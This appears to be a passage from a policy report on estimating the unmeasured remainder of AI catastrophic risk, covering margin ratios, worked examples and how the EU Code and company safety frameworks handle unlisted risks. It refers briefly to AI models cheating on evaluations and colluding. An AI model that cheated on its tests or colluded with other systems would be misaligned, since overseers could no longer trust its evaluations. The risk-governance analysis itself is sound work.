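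Hindsight makes past surprises look more predictable than they were. The EU's entry on collusion, METR's catalog of cheating and the first message of May 12 are easy to connect now, but the same lists and logs contained many other warnings that came to nothing. An analyst who looks for an earlier description of a capability will nearly always find one. By that standard, every case in this record was a named gap or a poor proxy, and none was an unconceived capability. This may be because such capabilities are rare. It may also be because people describe AI dangers so freely, and in such general terms, that almost any event fits an earlier description.

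Tests written after an event also make it harder to tell how often capabilities appeared before any test for them. Once OpenAI had built its evaluation, a similar tendency in the next model would count as a measured risk, and someone who looked only at the current tests would conclude that testers had the problem covered. To avoid this mistake, an analyst needs to know when each test came into use and when the capability first appeared. Both dates are known to within a few weeks for the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI reconstructed the history after a serious incident, whereas for most capabilities the recorded date of first appearance is just the date somebody happened to notice them.

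In the agent cases, people had described the danger in general terms before it appeared, but they lacked a test in the right setting: with several agents together, with real internet access, or without the finished product's safeguards. The record supports this narrow conclusion better than it supports a rate. Much of the remaining risk over the next year or so may also come from dangers that people have described but not tested for in the right setting. A developer can look for these by reviewing the dangers others have named and checking under which conditions, if any, somebody has tested its system for them.

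## What a number for the remainder changes in a decision

Past AI surprises don't provide a clean base rate, so any number for the unmeasured remainder will be rough. A rough number is still useful if it leads to a better decision than leaving the remainder out. Whether it does depends on what the developer or regulator is deciding.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1% chance per year that an AI system causes a catastrophe, and the developer's risk model puts the known risk at 0.4%. With a margin ratio of 1, unknown causes add as much risk as known ones, so the total is 0.8% and the system passes. NASA's analysts suggest a ratio of 4 for novel designs built in a hurry, which would bring the total to 2.0%, and the system would fail.

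The developer and the regulator only have to agree on whether the ratio is above 1.5, not on its exact value. With a known risk K and a limit L, the system passes if the ratio is no higher than L/K − 1, which is 1.5 here. NASA's guidelines for systems without a long record give ratios from about 1 to 9. Over that range, a system with a known risk below 0.1% always passes and one with a known risk above 0.5% always fails, so the choice of ratio affects the decision only when the known risk is between those values.

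### Comparisons in which the remainder cancels

Many decisions involve no limit on total risk. A developer may be choosing between a filter that leaves a known risk of 0.4% and one that leaves 0.3%. If unknown dangers add 1.6% with either filter, the totals are 2.0% and 1.9%. The second filter's total is 0.1 percentage points lower, and the difference would be the same if the remainder were 0.4% or zero.

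Scaling both known risks by a ratio of 4 would instead give 2.0% and 1.5% and make the second filter's advantage look five times as large as it is.

Developers also compare their systems with their competitors'. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets extra conditions if the company goes ahead on the basis of a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. The remainder cancels in this comparison only if the competitors' systems have the same untested capabilities, which is least likely for the most advanced system on the market. The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the company's marginal contribution to it is small.

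### Choices that change the remainder

Suppose the developer of the system with a known risk of 0.4% has a month to make it safer. It can fix one known problem, which halves the known risk but doesn't change the remainder. Or it can release the system more slowly and search for unexpected behavior in the meantime, which cuts the remainder by, say, a quarter.

| Margin ratio | Total now | After the narrow fix | After the slower release |
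|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

A risk model without a term for the remainder gives the slower release no value. If the ratio is above 2, the slower release is the better use of the month. This is probably the best argument for putting a number on the remainder, because developers regularly have to divide their time between fixing known problems and looking for new ones.

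Testing can also move risk from the remainder into the known risk, which may make a developer that searches hard look riskier. Suppose a search reveals a danger that accounts for 0.2 percentage points, raising the known risk from 0.4% to 0.6%. If analysts still put the remainder at four times the known risk, the total rises from 2.0% to 3.0%. But the danger existed before anyone found it. If 2.0% was a fair estimate, the remainder should fall from 1.6% to 1.4%, and the total should stay at 2.0% until the developer fixes the problem. A very surprising discovery may be a reason to raise the total, but analysts should make that judgment separately rather than reapply the ratio automatically.

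### Comparing detailed scenarios with a limit

Murray and colleagues built the most detailed AI risk models, but they chose detail over breadth, so the models do not produce a total that a regulator could compare with a limit. Together, their nine cyber models give at best a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator could fail a system if that bound exceeded the limit, but a bound below the limit would never be enough to pass it.

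Murray and colleagues suggest a way to use such models anyway. Modelers first work out how a scenario relates to the broader category it represents. They then translate the general limit into a limit for that scenario, determine how strong the safeguards must be to stay below it, and measure the safeguards.

For example, if society will accept $1 billion a year in added damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and a ransomware scenario represents a tenth of that category, the scenario's limit is $100 million a year. If the true share is a twentieth, the limit should be $50 million. The share serves the same purpose as the completeness factor in Everett and Dezfuli's method. Modelers still have to judge how much is missing, but their judgment now affects the limit instead of the estimate.

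Touzet and colleagues describe a possible regulatory system based on such comparisons. Developers would have to model their risks, and independent experts would audit those risk models. Regulators would then compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for release. The proposal leaves policymakers to choose the limits. Murray and colleagues cite a precedent from aviation, where US rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

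A catastrophe does the same harm whether or not its cause was on a list of known risks, so a limit on harm to society has to apply to the total risk. A regulator that compares only the known risk with the limit enforces a looser limit than it announced. If the unmeasured risk is actually four times the known risk, an announced limit of 1% allows a total risk of up to 5%.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilistic estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs both, so they would not rely on the comparison alone. But they say developers cannot yet give strong guarantees, because developers do not design a model's inner workings by hand.

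### Unlisted risks in the EU Code and company frameworks

Current rules mostly require AI developers to search for further risks, and sometimes to add a safety margin, but not to estimate what the search has missed. The EU's Code of Practice is the most explicit. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025 for developers of the most advanced models, names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Signatories must also list other possible risks, using sources such as incidents and near misses. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behavior.

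Signatories must then estimate the probability and severity of each risk they have identified, though a label such as "moderate" is enough. They do not have to estimate risks that their search missed. For the four named risks, they must also define measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, so a capability that nobody measures cannot move a model into a higher tier.

The Code requires a safety margin but sets no minimum size for it. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, safeguards that fail, and weaknesses in the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation. It must also account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a company could do by calculating something like NASA's margin ratios from the errors in earlier risk assessments.

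Signatories must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and a regulator could read that phrase to include the remainder. CSET, the Georgetown center that published Lohn's brief, summarizes the goal more narrowly as an acceptable level of risk "across all identified risks".

One exemption in the Code relies on the remainder being equal for two models. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and its developer neither foresees a materially different scenario nor knows of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. But two models with equal scores may have very different untested capabilities, and the Code guards against this mainly by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

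According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first company framework for managing AI risk in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, requires regular risk reports. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose which threats to assess, analyze the risk that remains from each after safeguards, and assess the overall risk. The rules for these reports do not require an estimate or a margin for threats outside the chosen set.

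Anthropic's first report under this system, from February 2026, focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that this list is not exhaustive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant to risk only if it meets five criteria, including that it is measurable. A named gap can meet this criterion if somebody could build a test for it, but a capability nobody has thought of cannot. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* also introduces research categories for emerging capabilities, where the company can put dangers it does not yet track.

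Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built mainly around capability thresholds. In the previous version, the company derived these from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include a systematic search for risks. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, but a path to harm that no one foresaw would still have no threshold.

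Companies sometimes act on risks they cannot measure, without assigning them a probability. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. A probability would have helped OpenAI decide how much evidence should be enough to end its delay.

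### False precision

A total of 2.0% looks like a measurement even if four-fifths of it is a guess. But Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, in a way that verbal ratings don't. They also point out that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage is much easier to refute than a prediction of a "significant" increase.

This works well for ransomware, where people can count the damage, but less well for a remainder made up of rare catastrophes. If the total risk is 0.8% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 92%, and if it is 2.0%, the chance is still 82%. Ten years without one would therefore hardly help anyone choose between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 4.

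Verbal ratings are no easier to check than numerical ones. Anthropic's February report called the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. Without a figure, a reader cannot tell how large the risk would have to be for "very low" to be wrong.

Reporting a range, or Lohn's belief and plausibility, would avoid the false precision. But with ratios from 1 to 9, the total in the example is between 0.8% and 4.0%. The limit falls within that range, so the range doesn't settle the decision.

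### A term that is easy to adjust

A developer needs a ratio of 1.5 or less to release the system in the example. Under NASA's guidelines, it could justify a ratio of about 1 by describing itself as careful and unhurried. A critic could justify a ratio of 9 by describing the same company less favorably, and hardly any data would contradict either description.

Leaving the remainder out of an estimate amounts to setting it to zero, as Everett and Dezfuli point out, but including it as an adjustable term can also do harm. A regulator who knows the remainder is missing can set a stricter limit to compensate. If the developer supplies a convenient ratio of 1, the regulator may believe the estimate already covers everything and drop the extra caution. The person who chooses the ratio should therefore have no stake in the release.

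### A constant that hides differences between models

Suppose two models have known risks of 0.1% and 0.4%, and a regulator adds 1.6% to each for unknown causes. The totals are 1.7% and 2.0%. The second model's known risk is four times the first's, but its total risk is only about 18% higher, so its developer may see little reason to improve the model.

But the difference is still 0.3 percentage points, and fixing the second model's known problems would prevent as much harm as before. If the remainder really is that large, 18% is the correct comparison of the totals. Engineers who want to know which model handles the known dangers better can compare the known risks directly.

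A more serious problem is that adding the same constant to every system's known risk doesn't help separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. If a regulator added 1.6 percentage points to every system's risk and raised the limit from 1% to 2.6%, it would approve exactly the same systems as before. Using the same ratio for every system is equivalent to applying a safety margin, since multiplying every known risk by five and limiting the total to 1% is the same as limiting the known risk to 0.2%. Such a ratio can help a regulator decide how strict the limit should be, but it distinguishes between systems only if it varies, for example because one developer has searched for dangerous capabilities more thoroughly than another.

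### Publishing both results and fixing the ratio early

Developers can reduce these problems by publishing the result with and without the term. In the example, they would report a known risk of 0.4%, a total of 0.8% to 4.0%, and a break-even ratio of 1.5. Readers could then apply their own ratio, and engineers could still see the differences between models.

A regulator could make manipulation harder by fixing the ratio before anyone knows the results. The rule would state which ratio applies to which kind of system, what evidence would lower it, and who judges that evidence. A developer whose total came out at 2.0% could not then decide that its management justified a ratio of 1.

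People also have to be able to carry out the rule. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for further growth in the scale of its models. The company admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

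Developers could test a ratio on minor incidents, which are frequent enough to count. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions in advance for studies of how much AI helps attackers. Before a release, a developer could similarly predict that half the harm from minor incidents in the following year will come from causes outside its published list, a ratio of 1. If three-quarters of the harm came from such causes, the actual ratio would be 3. Catastrophes may not follow the same pattern, but a developer that is badly wrong about minor incidents has little reason to trust its ratio for major ones.

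Fixing a ratio early can also lock in a mistake, so the regulator has to be able to raise the ratio if an event like the Hugging Face attack suggests that it is too low. The regulator could apply increases immediately and decreases only to systems that developers have not yet assessed. This would sometimes delay a safe system, but no developer could get a failed system approved by arguing for a lower ratio afterward.
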